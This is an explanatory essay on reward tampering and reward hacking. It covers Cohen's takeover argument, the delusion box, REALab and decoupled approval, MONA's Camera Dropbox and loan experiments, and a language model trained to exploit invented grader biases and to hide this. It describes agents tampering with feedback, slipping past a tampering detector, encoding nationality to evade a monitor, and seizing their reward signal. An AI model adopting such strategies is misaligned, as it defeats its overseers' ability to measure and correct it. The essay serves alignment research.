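Honest work brings a reward of 0.6N, so the test is worthwhile if N is greater than 2.25, that is, if at least three steps remain. With a credence of one in a million, the agent would need about 250,000 steps, or just under three days at one step per second.

The risk of being caught matters more than the length of the future. Suppose the test leads people to switch the agent off permanently with probability q, after which it earns nothing. Over a long future, the test is then worth about 0.64 × (1 − q) per step, which beats 0.6 only if q is below 6.25%. Extending the future further doesn't raise this limit, because the agent would lose all the extra time if it were shut down. An agent that already earns 0.99 from honest work should accept a risk of only about 0.1%, because it has so little to gain.

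### The six assumptions

Cohen and colleagues make six assumptions about sufficiently advanced agents. Under the first four, the agent has a reason to test the hypotheses and then to interfere with its reward. The other two make this dangerous.

1. The agent forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as people do, including hypotheses about where reward comes from. This puts the signal hypothesis on the table. Cohen's example is an agent that plays a long series of new video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use the first few rounds of each game to find out what earns reward there.
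2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. This gives it a reason to experiment. Cohen has designed an agent that breaks this assumption. It considers many plausible hypotheses and judges each plan by the worst outcome that any of them predicts, so it tends to avoid unfamiliar plans.
3. The agent has no overwhelming initial bias against the signal hypothesis. Without this assumption, its credence could be too small to justify a test. Cohen expects the assumption to fail for a chess program, because "reward comes from winning" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that simulates chess. But an agent whose work already requires it to understand cameras and computers can add the signal hypothesis at little cost.
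4. Testing is cheap. This lets the agent discover that the signal hypothesis is right. The assumption can fail for a myopic agent, meaning one that cares only about the next few rewards, because a test takes up more of the time that matters to it.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it. This makes it likely that some plan would secure the signal against human interference. Cohen suggests breaking the assumption by sealing the agent and its operator in a room, and having the agent care only about rewards it receives before the operator leaves.
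6. The agent can probably beat a less capable opponent whenever winning is possible. People would try to stop it, and this assumption implies that they would fail.

An agent that has covered the camera still has a reason to take over the world, because someone could remove the paper, or a comet could one day hit the building. Cohen argues that an agent that maximises long-run reward has no natural stopping point, since it can always make permanent maximum reward slightly more certain. It would use all the energy it could get to protect the signal, and people need some of that energy to grow food. Changing its own memory so that the reward always reads 1 would not be enough either, because people could still shut the agent down.

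Using other AI systems as guards doesn't reassure him. If the guards also care about reward, the more advanced agent could offer them maximum reward for ever in return for not interfering.

Assumption 5 seems the weakest of the six. The lack of a proof that something is impossible is not much evidence that anyone could do it, and taking over the world is unusually difficult. Cohen also doubts that the argument applies to agents too weak to take over. People would switch such an agent off if it did anything that looked bad, so behaving well is its best way to earn reward. This makes the argument hard to test in advance, because it implies that supervised agents will behave well until they are able to take over.

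### The delusion box

The idea that a capable agent would fake its own reward predates this argument. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a delusion box, which sits between an agent and the rest of its environment and changes the agent's observations however the agent chooses. The box is a mathematical version of wireheading, a term from experiments in which rats neglected food to send current through a wire to their brains' pleasure centres. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses the word for any manipulation of the process that measures reward, so wireheading in this sense is a form of tampering.

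Let P be the agent's credence that it has a delusion box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has one but doesn't use it. Rewards run from 0 to 1. The expected reward from using the box is at least P, since the agent can give itself a reward of 1 if the box exists. The expected reward from not using it is at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes the agent would earn the maximum reward of 1 if there were no box. The agent will therefore use the box if P is greater than 1/(2 − r̄), and may use it at lower values of P.

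With r̄ = 0.6, this threshold is about 71%. In the paper example, the agent could gain from a test at a credence of only 10%. Ring and Orseau's threshold is higher because their calculation makes assumptions that strongly favor honest work, and because it doesn't include a trial that gives up little reward and lets the agent return to its job afterward.

Ring and Orseau also considered agents that don't seek reward. An agent that tries to reach a goal defined by its observations will use the box to produce the observations that meet the goal. One that tries to predict its observations will use the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids using the box constantly, because it can learn more from the real environment.

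They then let the environment alter the agent's program. In a simple case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly as an agent whose only aim is to survive would. It sets its reward to 1 and works to keep its program intact, much as Cohen's agent guards its signal. Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments, not full proofs, and their agents are ideal reasoners that no computer could run.

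### Utility over the inferred world

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) proposed a way to remove an agent's incentive to use the delusion box. The agent infers a model of the environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of the world in that model. Hibbard illustrates this with his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about their happiness. A fake picture of happy dogs wouldn't make the dogs any happier, and it would make it harder for him to know how they were.

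In one of his two worked examples, the agent watches a switch through a sensor. The switch keeps its position for four steps and then moves at random. The agent scores 1 each time it predicts the position correctly, and it can overwrite what its sensor shows. If it leaves the sensor alone, it is always right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it keeps overwriting the sensor, it loses track of the switch and its average falls to 0.5, so the agent leaves the sensor alone.

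This removes the motive for faking observations, as long as the utility function refers to the right part of the model. Hibbard shows this with examples but does not prove it for a broad class of agents. His agent protects its sensors because it needs them to keep track of an unpredictable world. In a completely predictable world, it would have no reason to keep watching once its model was accurate.

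The difficult part is making the utility function refer to the right thing. The agent learns its model after the designer has written the utility function, so the designer can't know what the model will contain. Hibbard suggests that the designer write descriptions, which an algorithm then matches to the finished model. To make an agent care about John Smith's health, for example, the designer might supply Smith's name, address and photographs. Hibbard accepts that a description may match nothing in the model.

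It could also match the wrong thing, such as Smith's apparent health according to his medical records. Finding the right match is essentially the direct translator's task in the diamond vault. If the agent has to learn from rewards which part of its model matters, the ambiguity between world and signal comes back. Hibbard also proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent will not choose to change its utility function, which is reassuring only if the function refers to the right thing.

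The agent's model also has to be accurate. Hibbard (2013) replies in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent with a bad model would have simpler problems than wireheading. For example, it might mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself while drying its hair. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses other designs that aim to remove the incentive to tamper.

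### Does a trained agent want reward?

In his 2013 note, Hibbard also explains why he doesn't become a drug addict. He can foresee that addiction would make him stop valuing his health and his wife, and he cares about them now. AI safety researcher Alex Turner thinks ordinary reinforcement learning could produce agents that reason in much the same way, without anyone writing them a utility function.

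Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. It argues that training is unlikely to produce such an agent. The essay mainly addresses policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust a network to make actions that led to high reward more likely. The trained network is called a policy because it determines what the agent does in each situation.

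Suppose someone presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the reward. Most of these deal with recognising rubbish and picking it up, so the robot comes to care about rubbish. Later it learns that pressing the button changes its behaviour. It could press the button itself, but that would be a bad plan by its current aims, because it can predict that doing so would train it to press buttons instead of tidying up.

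Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, since evolution selected for passing on genes, yet most people don't make that their main aim. Selecting for reward also selects equally for anything that always comes with it. If the robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as earning reward.

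Turner accepts that an ideal agent built explicitly to maximise reward would wirehead, but he objects to treating trained networks as such agents. In a 2026 talk on reward in natural agents, de Font Reaulx similarly distinguishes reward as a signal that updates behaviour from reward as something an agent tries to achieve.

Turner also accepts that an agent that happens to press the button early in training will become more likely to press it again, and he recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent understands what it does. Something like this may have happened in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), where agents could top up their own satiation signal. They learned to do so in both small tasks, even though the total reward available from the signal was capped. A modest penalty for resetting the signal returned them to their task. The agents were trained with PPO, one of the policy-gradient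 methods Turner discusses. PPO can produce this behaviour just by strengthening an action that led to reward, so the result doesn't show that the agents had a hypothesis about reward or wanted it for its own sake.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, objected in the comments on Turner's essay that a policy that chooses whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to earn more reward than one that tries to complete the task. Training should therefore favour the reward-seeking policy, unless the reward matches the task perfectly. The researcher Steve Byrnes replied that an agent may come to care about the task first, and then avoid the experiences that would teach it to care about reward. He would soften Turner's claim to say that a trained agent won't necessarily try to maximise reward.

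### Where Cohen and Turner part

In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen replies that the argument doesn't depend on whether an agent wants reward in any deep sense. It needs only a policy that is very good at earning reward, including in unfamiliar situations. The video-game agent must watch its score to find out what it should be doing, so it treats some observations as evidence about its goal, and it can interfere with those observations. Cohen finds it hard to believe that an agent could earn far more reward than any person without trying to.

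He doesn't think evolution is a good counterexample, because it optimises slowly and crudely. It has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, for instance. A learning algorithm with a model of the world could train a policy on imagined cases of that kind before they happened.

Cohen also describes Turner's robot in his own terms. To him, saying that an agent just wants to win at chess is the same as saying that it is completely convinced that reward comes from winning. On this reading, assumption 3 fails for the agents Turner describes, and Cohen would expect that only if they had an enormous bias towards the world hypothesis.

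But wanting something is different from believing that it brings reward. In the paper test, an agent that believes the world hypothesis should abandon it when the paper earns a reward of 1. A robot that wants a clean floor can learn the same fact about its reward and keep cleaning. It can do this without being biased or mistaken about where reward comes from, because its aim doesn't depend on what produces the reward.

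Cohen and Turner can therefore agree that past data fit both hypotheses, that the test would favour the signal, and that an agent built to maximise reward would act on the result. They disagree about what training by reward produces. Cohen expects that an agent good enough at earning reward in new settings will keep revising its goal to fit the reward it observes. Turner expects the agent to form aims from whatever it was doing when reward arrived, and then protect them from further change.

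A player can use a video game's score to learn the rules and still not want points from a hacked scoreboard, so the video games don't settle the question. The outcome depends more on how often the agent meets cases during training where earning reward and doing the task require different actions. If it meets them often, training will tend to favour pursuing reward, as Christiano argued. If it rarely meets them, or deliberately avoids them, training may never correct an agent that cares only about the task.

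Turner's position does not rule out interference with the reward. In his essay, his collaborator Quintin Pope remarks that an AI would probably want to control the button to stop people from changing its values. The agent's reason might make little difference to people who could no longer correct it.

In 2025 Turner withdrew one of his arguments. He had assumed that an agent would form other aims before it knew anything about reward. But language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training could reinforce thoughts about reward from the start. He now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that standard reinforcement learning will not produce one unless somebody tries to make one.

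## Simulated worlds in which the agent can reach its own feedback

Cohen's argument that capable agents will intervene in their reward is hard to test on the systems it describes. Simulated worlds with simpler agents are easier to study, but most build in Sutton and Barto's assumption that the agent can't change how its reward is computed.

### Why the standard model has no room for tampering

The usual model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a function r(s, a) that gives the reward for taking action a in state s. The agent receives exactly r(s, a), and the model has no separate true reward from which this could differ. If the agent seizes its own reward button, the model can only represent this as reaching a state with a high reward, so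 seizing the button counts as correct behaviour.

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, added that quantity. Their Corrupt Feedback MDP keeps r as the measure of success but hides it from the agent, which learns from separate feedback instead. Each step runs as follows:

1. In state s, the agent takes an action and sends a query k to its supervisor.
2. The supervisor replies with the true feedback, d = δ(s, k).
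3. The world moves to a new state s′, and the agent receives c(s′, k, d), where c is the corruption function.

Normally c returns d unchanged. Tampering means reaching a state in which c returns something else. Suppose a user would rate an assistant's work 3 out of 10, but the assistant has found a way to add 5 to every rating. The assistant then receives a label of 8, while the latent truth, r, stays as low as before.

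The designer can choose what the agent asks the supervisor. If the agent always asks about the action it has just taken and the supervisor replies with its reward, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent could also ask about an action it didn't take, or ask for a demonstration. The model assumes that the supervisor's reply d is accurate before anything corrupts it, so it leaves out graders who make honest mistakes.

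### Feedback stored in blocks

REALab is a three-dimensional simulated world with no protected reward channel. It stores each reward as the distance between two blocks along one axis. A program writes the reward by moving one block, the offset block, and the agent then reads the distance. If the agent nudges the offset block, it corrupts only the next reading. But pushing the other block, the base, 20 units in the right direction makes every later reading 20 too high, because the program keeps placing the offset block relative to the base's original position.

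In the main task, Unlock Door, small apples worth 1 lie around a large room. A large apple worth 10 sits behind a door, which the agent opens by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first. The ordinary reinforcement learning agent instead went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples, because moving a block changed the reading by far more than an apple was worth.

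The blocks are a crude stand-in for a human supervisor. A personal assistant has to learn how its user reacts in order to do its job, but an agent in REALab can collect every apple without learning that the blocks exist. When the blocks were too far from the apples, agents never discovered that they could move the blocks, so Kumar and colleagues had to adjust the distance in several experiments. They therefore treat REALab as a one-sided test. An agent that tampers there should worry its designers, but one that doesn't might still tamper elsewhere.

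### Asking about one action while taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used REALab to test a remedy that builds on earlier work by Paul Christiano. The supervisor gives approval, a score for how good an action is with its long-term consequences already counted. The agent can then pick the action with the highest expected score at each step, without adding up later rewards. Decoupled approval changes which action the score is about:

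1. In state s, the agent draws an action a from its policy and takes it.
2. It separately draws a second action k from the same policy, and asks how good k would be in state s.
3. The supervisor's score for k comes back through a channel that action a may have corrupted.
4. Training uses that score to make k more or less likely in future.

Suppose that working deserves a score of 1 and tampering a score of 0, but that tampering adds 10 to the score the agent receives. An agent that always asks about the action it has just taken receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose that a decoupled agent, which chooses the action it asks about independently of the action it takes, tampers half the time. The extra 10 arrives on half of the steps, whichever action the agent asks about, so the average score is 6 for working and 5 for tampering. The difference stays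 at its true value of 1 however often the agent tampers.

In the proof for policy-gradient training, the average update splits into a part due to the true approval and a part due to corruption. Since the agent draws a and k independently, the corruption part equals the average corruption multiplied by the average of ∇ log π(k | s), the direction that makes the queried action more likely. This gradient averages to zero because the action probabilities always add up to 1.

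A second version uses Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action. Decoupling alone was not enough here because the policy changes during training. When it favours tampering, the agent both tampers more and asks about tampering more, so questions about tampering tend to coincide with inflated scores. Uesato and colleagues corrected for this by making updates larger for questions the agent was less likely to have asked. In 100 trials of a toy problem with the scores above, the agent with the correction preferred working in more than 80% of steps in 98 trials. It did so in 15 trials without the correction and in none without decoupling.

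The Unlock Door results, averaged over two training runs, were:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
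| Ordinary, with protected true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

An episode counted as tampering if the reading was ever wrong by more than 10, so the last agent's 6% came from disturbing blocks that had no effect on its reward. Most of the improvement came from approval with one-step optimisation. Those agents gathered apples normally and moved a block only when they happened to pass one. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering.

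The penalty failed. The detector had caught every case of tampering by an existing agent, but an agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and escaped detection in 46% of episodes.

The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the score for every query. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, because some actions can raise their own scores more than those of other actions. For example, an assistant might convince its supervisor that persuasion is good. If tampering adds 10 only to queries about tampering, the average score for tampering is 10p, where p is how often the agent tampers. This exceeds the score of 1 for working once p is above 10%. They suspect that decoupling still helps when such actions are rare, but they leave the proof to future work.

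The supervisor's scores also have to be accurate, even for actions that nobody took. In these experiments, the scores came from a network trained on the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to imagine the consequences of each hypothetical action, and might get them wrong.

### A graphical test for what an agent can gain

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to analyse designs that avoid tampering. In these diagrams, squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are what it maximises and circles are everything else. Arrows show what can affect what. However capable an agent is, it can gain from influencing a quantity X only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions through X to something it maximises. Even with such a path, the agent may have no reason to influence X, since an arrow only means that an effect is possible.

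A second rule covers cases in which every path from X to the reward goes through the agent's later actions. In those cases, the agent's only reason to influence X is to learn more from it.

An agent can tamper with its reward function, which is the program that calculates the reward, or with the inputs to that function. In Cohen's example, the agent would tamper with the reward function by editing the program that reads the magic box, and with the inputs by holding a piece of paper in front of the camera. A self-driving car also tampers with the inputs if it exploits a GPS bug so that it seems to have arrived. For an ordinary agent, the diagram contains one path from action to reward function to reward, and another from action to observation to reward.

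To compare remedies for the first kind, Everitt and colleagues use a small grid on which an agent should bring diamonds to a goal area. By mistake, its reward function initially rewards rocks instead. Visiting the user corrects the mistake, and standing on certain tiles changes the settings directly. The best policy for each design is different:

| Design | What the agent does | What the guarantee assumes |
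|---|---|---|
| Maximise whatever reward arrives | Changes the settings so that both rocks and diamonds pay, and collects both | No guarantee |
| Judge the future by the present reward function, allowing for later changes | Avoids the user so that the function stays the same, and collects rocks | Guarantees only that the agent has no reason to alter the function except to preserve it |
| Judge the future by the present reward function, planning as if it will never change | Doesn't avoid the user or touch the settings, and ends up collecting diamonds | The function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and it scores the state of the world, not its own settings |
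| Treat corrections as evidence about what the user wants | Visits the user, then collects diamonds | The designer has correctly described how corrections depend on what the user wants |
| Use the reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds | The agent can learn how the user responds, and the safe policy barely influences the user |

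An agent that treats corrections as evidence needs a model of the annotator, just as Dawid and Skene's method and the Bradley-Terry formula do. A common model assumes that the user acts roughly rationally. That model does not describe a correction the agent has tampered with, and an agent with the wrong model may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

An agent that predicts what the user would have chosen avoids this problem, because it can learn from experience how users respond. But it too may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made that correction under the safe policy.

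The main remedy for tampering with inputs is Hibbard's proposal to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. The proposal works only if the reward function reads those beliefs correctly and the agent has no reason to alter the model that produces them. An agent that plans as if that model will never change has no such reason. Everitt and colleagues also point out that an agent with its own separate camera has one less reason to protect the camera its reward function uses.

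### Choosing which parent to ask

An agent that learns its goal from people may be able to choose what it learns without corrupting any message. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, defines two properties that would prevent this. A learning process turns everything the agent has seen into probabilities for its possible goals. The process is unriggable if the agent's choice of actions can't change the probabilities it should expect to end up with. It is uninfluenceable if what the agent learns depends only on facts about the environment that it can discover but not change. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse isn't true.

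Suppose an agent must find out whether to become a banker or a doctor by asking one parent, and whichever parent it asks settles the matter. It is 90% sure that its mother would say "doctor" and 90% sure that its father would say "banker". Banking is easy for it, so it would score 10 if banking were its goal, but only 4 if its goal were medicine. The expected scores are:

- Ask the mother: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6
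- Ask the father: 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4

The agent asks its father because it can guess what he will say. Both parents answer honestly, and the agent records the answer correctly. But its choice of parent moves the expected probability of the banking goal from 10% to 90%, so the process is riggable.

The agent would even give up points to rig the answer. If visiting the father loses the agent 1 point whatever the goal turns out to be, asking him is still worth 8.4. An agent that stayed at home and took the same job would score 1 point more by both the banker's standard and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues show that, in general, an agent may accept a guaranteed loss under every possible goal in order to push its learning towards an easier one.

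The designer can fix the problem in the example by deciding in advance that the mother's opinion counts, whether or not the agent asks her. Her opinion is then a fact for the agent to discover. Asking the father and becoming a banker has an expected score of only 1 if his answer gives no information about hers. In a simulation where the mother's statement defined the correct goal, the standard agent estimated its success to be higher than its true reward.

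An agent can still manipulate an unriggable learning process. Suppose the mother always names the job that is harder to enter that year, and each job is equally likely to be the harder one. The agent would score 4 for the harder job and 10 for the easier one. If it secretly reverses her answer, it gets the easier goal every time, yet the probability of each goal, averaged over the years, remains 50%. The process is therefore unriggable with respect to that choice, but not uninfluenceable.

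The guarantee therefore depends on fixing, before the agent acts, which facts define its goal, and this is difficult outside a toy problem. Armstrong and colleagues note that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and that a designer who relies on "asking a parent" has to define both "asking" and "parent". Uninfluenceable learning also doesn't stop an agent from speeding up its learning in harmful ways. Everitt and colleagues give the example of forcefully interrogating the user.

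### One step at a time, with an overseer's foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind returned to one-step optimisation in *MONA* (2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want. At each step the agent maximises the sum of the immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Training never passes a later reward back to an earlier action.

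MONA removes every path in the causal diagram from an action to rewards at later steps. The agent therefore has no incentive to prepare a hack that increases reward at a later step, even if it is able to. It can still increase its reward by making its current action look better to the overseer than it is, so MONA does not prevent single-step hacks.

The Camera Dropbox experiment puts an agent and two boxes on a four-by-four grid with a hole in one corner. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both. Farquhar and colleagues used two reward functions:

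- The observed reward, which the agent receives, gives 1 for each box.
- The ideal reward, which the agent never sees, gives 1 for the first box and takes away 1 for each further box.

The observed reward and the ideal reward both subtract 0.01 per step. Before that penalty, pushing in one box scores 1 on both measures, while blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes scores 2 on the observed reward and 0 on the ideal one.

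The simulated overseer scores each position by how well the best policy for the ideal reward would do from there. Moving a box towards the hole therefore raises the agent's score immediately. Blocking the camera increases the reward only when the second box goes in, and a one-step agent gives that later reward no weight.

The one-step agent did not learn the hack, and hacking became more common as the researchers let the agent optimise over more steps. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analysed the released data from neural-network training. In that data, ordinary reinforcement learning ended with 91.5% hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA ended with 0.0% and 99.9%. MONA also worked when training started from a policy that always hacked, so it does more than prevent the agent from discovering the hack.

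The overseer in this experiment had an unusual advantage because its estimates came from the ideal reward. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the estimates, the agent had to optimise over more steps to do the task well, which gives it more opportunity to hack. Even with a lot of noise, some number of steps still gave good performance without hacks.

Two experiments with language models are better evidence that MONA can work without a well-informed overseer, because MONA and ordinary training used the same imperfect rewards. In one, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The ordinary agent learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent scored lower on the agents' own tests but higher on a separate set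 of good tests.

In the other, a model summarised a loan application and then decided on it from the summary alone. Nationality perfectly predicted the "correct" decision in the data, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. The MONA agent scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

In all three experiments, MONA reduced only reward that the designers didn't want the agent to earn. On other tasks it could reduce useful performance, because it also discourages good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder before they recognised it as brilliant. Winning at Go is exactly defined, so there was no reason to discourage such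 moves. In 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems available then, because they thought people could still detect and correct those systems' hacks. But MONA doesn't have to limit an agent to what its overseer can do. The researchers prove that if the approval reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the agent will earn at least as much measured reward as the expert.

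MONA's protection depends on basing approval on predicted outcomes rather than observed ones. In a later part of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision and observing the outcome, a method they describe as conceptually related to decoupled approval. The frozen copy couldn't cooperate deliberately, but the agent learned to write summaries whose tone pushed the copy towards the rewarded decision, and the hack returned. Consequence-invariant training, part of Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI design, also aims to keep the effects of a system's outputs out of its training signal.

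MONA also requires steps small enough for the overseer to judge. In the programming task, an agent could still write, in a single step, a program that stores the expected answer to each test. Removing the incentive to hack doesn't guarantee good behaviour either, since an agent may carry out the first half of a hack by accident or hack for reasons it acquired elsewhere in training.

Heath began to test what happens when the overseer is a trained model. One classifier estimated the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it was part of a hack, and the first minus the second served as approval. In the best run, the agent did not hack, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may have had too little training to learn either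 the hack or the task.

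## A language model taught the errors of its grader

The agents in REALab and the Camera Dropbox learned to exploit their feedback by acting and seeing what earned reward. A language model can also learn about its grader from its training text, which may include research on reward models and the kinds of answers they overrate. Turner had this in mind when he raised his estimate of how likely reward optimisers are.

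Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, built a model at Anthropic that learned about graders in this way. It was a test case for four teams of human investigators, who would examine it without being told its aim. The researchers first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about the errors of reward models. They then trained it to exploit all but five of those errors, which makes it possible to check whether the model had learned a general strategy or only the specific behaviors it was trained on. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the work on Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download, and released the resulting model.

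Out-of-context reasoning is the use of a fact from training text that does not appear in the prompt. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an early example, in which researchers trained a model on statements about a fictional chatbot called Pangolin, including that it speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it replied in German. The paper lists Marks and colleagues' model as another example. A model trained on a description of a grader has to work out how to act on it, whereas the statements about Pangolin describe the chatbot's behavior directly.

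### Fifty-two errors, five of them held out

The documents discuss an Oxford study that never took place. It supposedly found 52 systematic errors, or biases, in the reward models that stand in for human judges in RLHF. For example:

- Recipes score higher if they include chocolate, even where it would ruin the dish.
- Python code scores higher if its variables have names like userName, although Python programmers normally write user_name.
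- Answers about health score lower if they advise seeing a doctor.
- Answers about politics score higher if they urge the reader to vote.
- Answers about law score higher if they tell the reader to call 9-1-1, the US emergency number.
- Poems score higher if a rhyming verse about the poem itself follows them.

The errors about 9-1-1 and poems were among the five held out.

Real reward models have less unusual faults. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined features such as flattery, padding and vagueness, and found that the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. Such errors would have made a poor test here because almost any training on human approval could make a model more flattering, whereas there are few possible explanations for a model adding a reminder to call 9-1-1 after a list of law schools.

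Marks and colleagues first trained the model to predict the text of the documents, much as it had learned from ordinary text before. They then fine-tuned it on answers written under special instructions, and used reinforcement learning to make it exploit the errors. Finally, they taught it to hide what it was doing. Hiding this would also earn a higher score from the imagined grader, since one of the 52 errors was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in RLHF might affect a model's behaviour. Apart from that error, the replication used 46 for the main training and 5 for the test.

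### Behaviour that nobody had rewarded

The documents covered all 52 errors, but the later training rewarded the model for exploiting only some of them. The held-out errors also became more common than they were after training on the documents alone. If the model had learned a separate habit for each rewarded error, such as adding chocolate to recipes, the held-out errors should have stayed about as common as before. When asked for a one-line poem, the finished model added a verse about the poem around 85% of the time, although nobody had trained it to write one.

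Part of this could come from a general habit of adding irrelevant remarks to answers. But that habit wouldn't determine which remark the model adds. The model must have learned the link between law and 9-1-1 from the documents, because it appeared there and in none of the behaviour that training rewarded.

One example shows both kinds of generalisation. Asked for top law schools, the model listed five, commented on their reputations and started a new paragraph. In 50 continuations sampled from that point, 42% mentioned calling 9-1-1 and 56% urged the user to vote. The voting reminder was a trained response to political questions that had spread to a legal one. The model was already likely to change the subject at that point, so these percentages don't measure how often it did so in legal conversations generally.

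Researchers at Anthropic later traced how the model produced these answers. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept, and found one for the errors in the fictional study. In ordinary text, this feature was active almost only in passages about the study or its findings. But when the researchers formatted 100 short prompts as conversations with an assistant, it was active in all of them. Without that formatting, it was active in only one, a request for a poem. The model had apparently associated what it had learned about graders with the role of assistant.

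Suppressing this feature and several related ones reduced the share of law-school continuations that mentioned 9-1-1 from 42% to 6% and removed the voting reminders. In the poem example, it lowered the probability of the extra verse, measured where the verse would begin, from about 48% to 12%. This is stronger evidence than the behaviour alone because it shows that the model's representation of the grader's errors helped cause the held-out behaviour.

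When the researchers asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", but here the features for reward-model errors contributed only weakly. Features for things like herbs pushed the answer towards chocolate more strongly, through a direct route that training seems to have created. Pushing the reward-model features in the opposite direction still changed the answer to "vegetables". The model had therefore learned a habit for this error as well as a general strategy, and both affected what it wrote. Only the held-out errors cleanly separate the strategy from the habit, because training never rewarded those errors and so could not have created a direct route to them.

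Another test used preferences that were not among the 52. The model read several news articles, one of which reported that reward models prefer something, such as bullet points, and then answered a question about a different article. In control versions, the article attributed the preference to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. During training, the gap between how often the Haiku model followed a reward model's preference and how often it followed anyone else's grew by 11 percentage points. The effect is modest, but it can't come from habits learned for particular errors or from a tendency to copy any preference in the prompt.

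### The replication on Llama 3.3 70B

Sheshadri and colleagues used the same documents but replaced the second part of training with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers and is simpler to run than reinforcement learning. For each prompt, they sampled six answers from the model trained on the documents. For four of these, they told the model to maximise its reward-model score and began its private planning with a sentence about exploiting the errors in the Oxford study. They sampled the other two without the instruction or the opening sentence. They left all the planning out of the training data.

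Another language model then scored each answer by counting the errors it exploited. A recipe that included chocolate and called for "2.0" eggs would score 2, because unnecessary decimal places were also on the list of errors. The researchers used DPO to train the model to prefer the two highest-scoring answers to the two lowest. They tried to remove every example where a held-out error appeared or could have appeared.

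The test covered five trained errors and all five held-out ones, with 100 questions for each error. DPO made both kinds more common, and later training in concealment did not reverse the increase. The main result therefore also holds for a different model and training method.

The result did not hold for every training method. When the researchers trained the model only to imitate the high-scoring answers, it exploited the trained errors more often than it had after reading the documents, but the held-out ones less often. They suspect that their filter let through some poems without the extra verse, and that imitating these taught the model to leave the verse out. DPO would not have taught this from a pair of poems that both lacked the verse, because it trains on the difference between two answers. If so, the failure had more to do with the data than with imitation in general, but the researchers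 did not rerun the experiment with a better filter. Marks and colleagues had also used imitation, followed by reinforcement learning.

The replication was also weaker on errors that the model first read about in a news article. After training, Llama favoured the reward model's preferences over other people's only slightly more than before, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. It may have learned to exploit the errors in the Oxford study without learning to do whatever a reward model is said to rate highly. Either strategy would produce the rise in held-out errors, since the documents had described those errors, but only the second would carry over to a grader the model had just read about.

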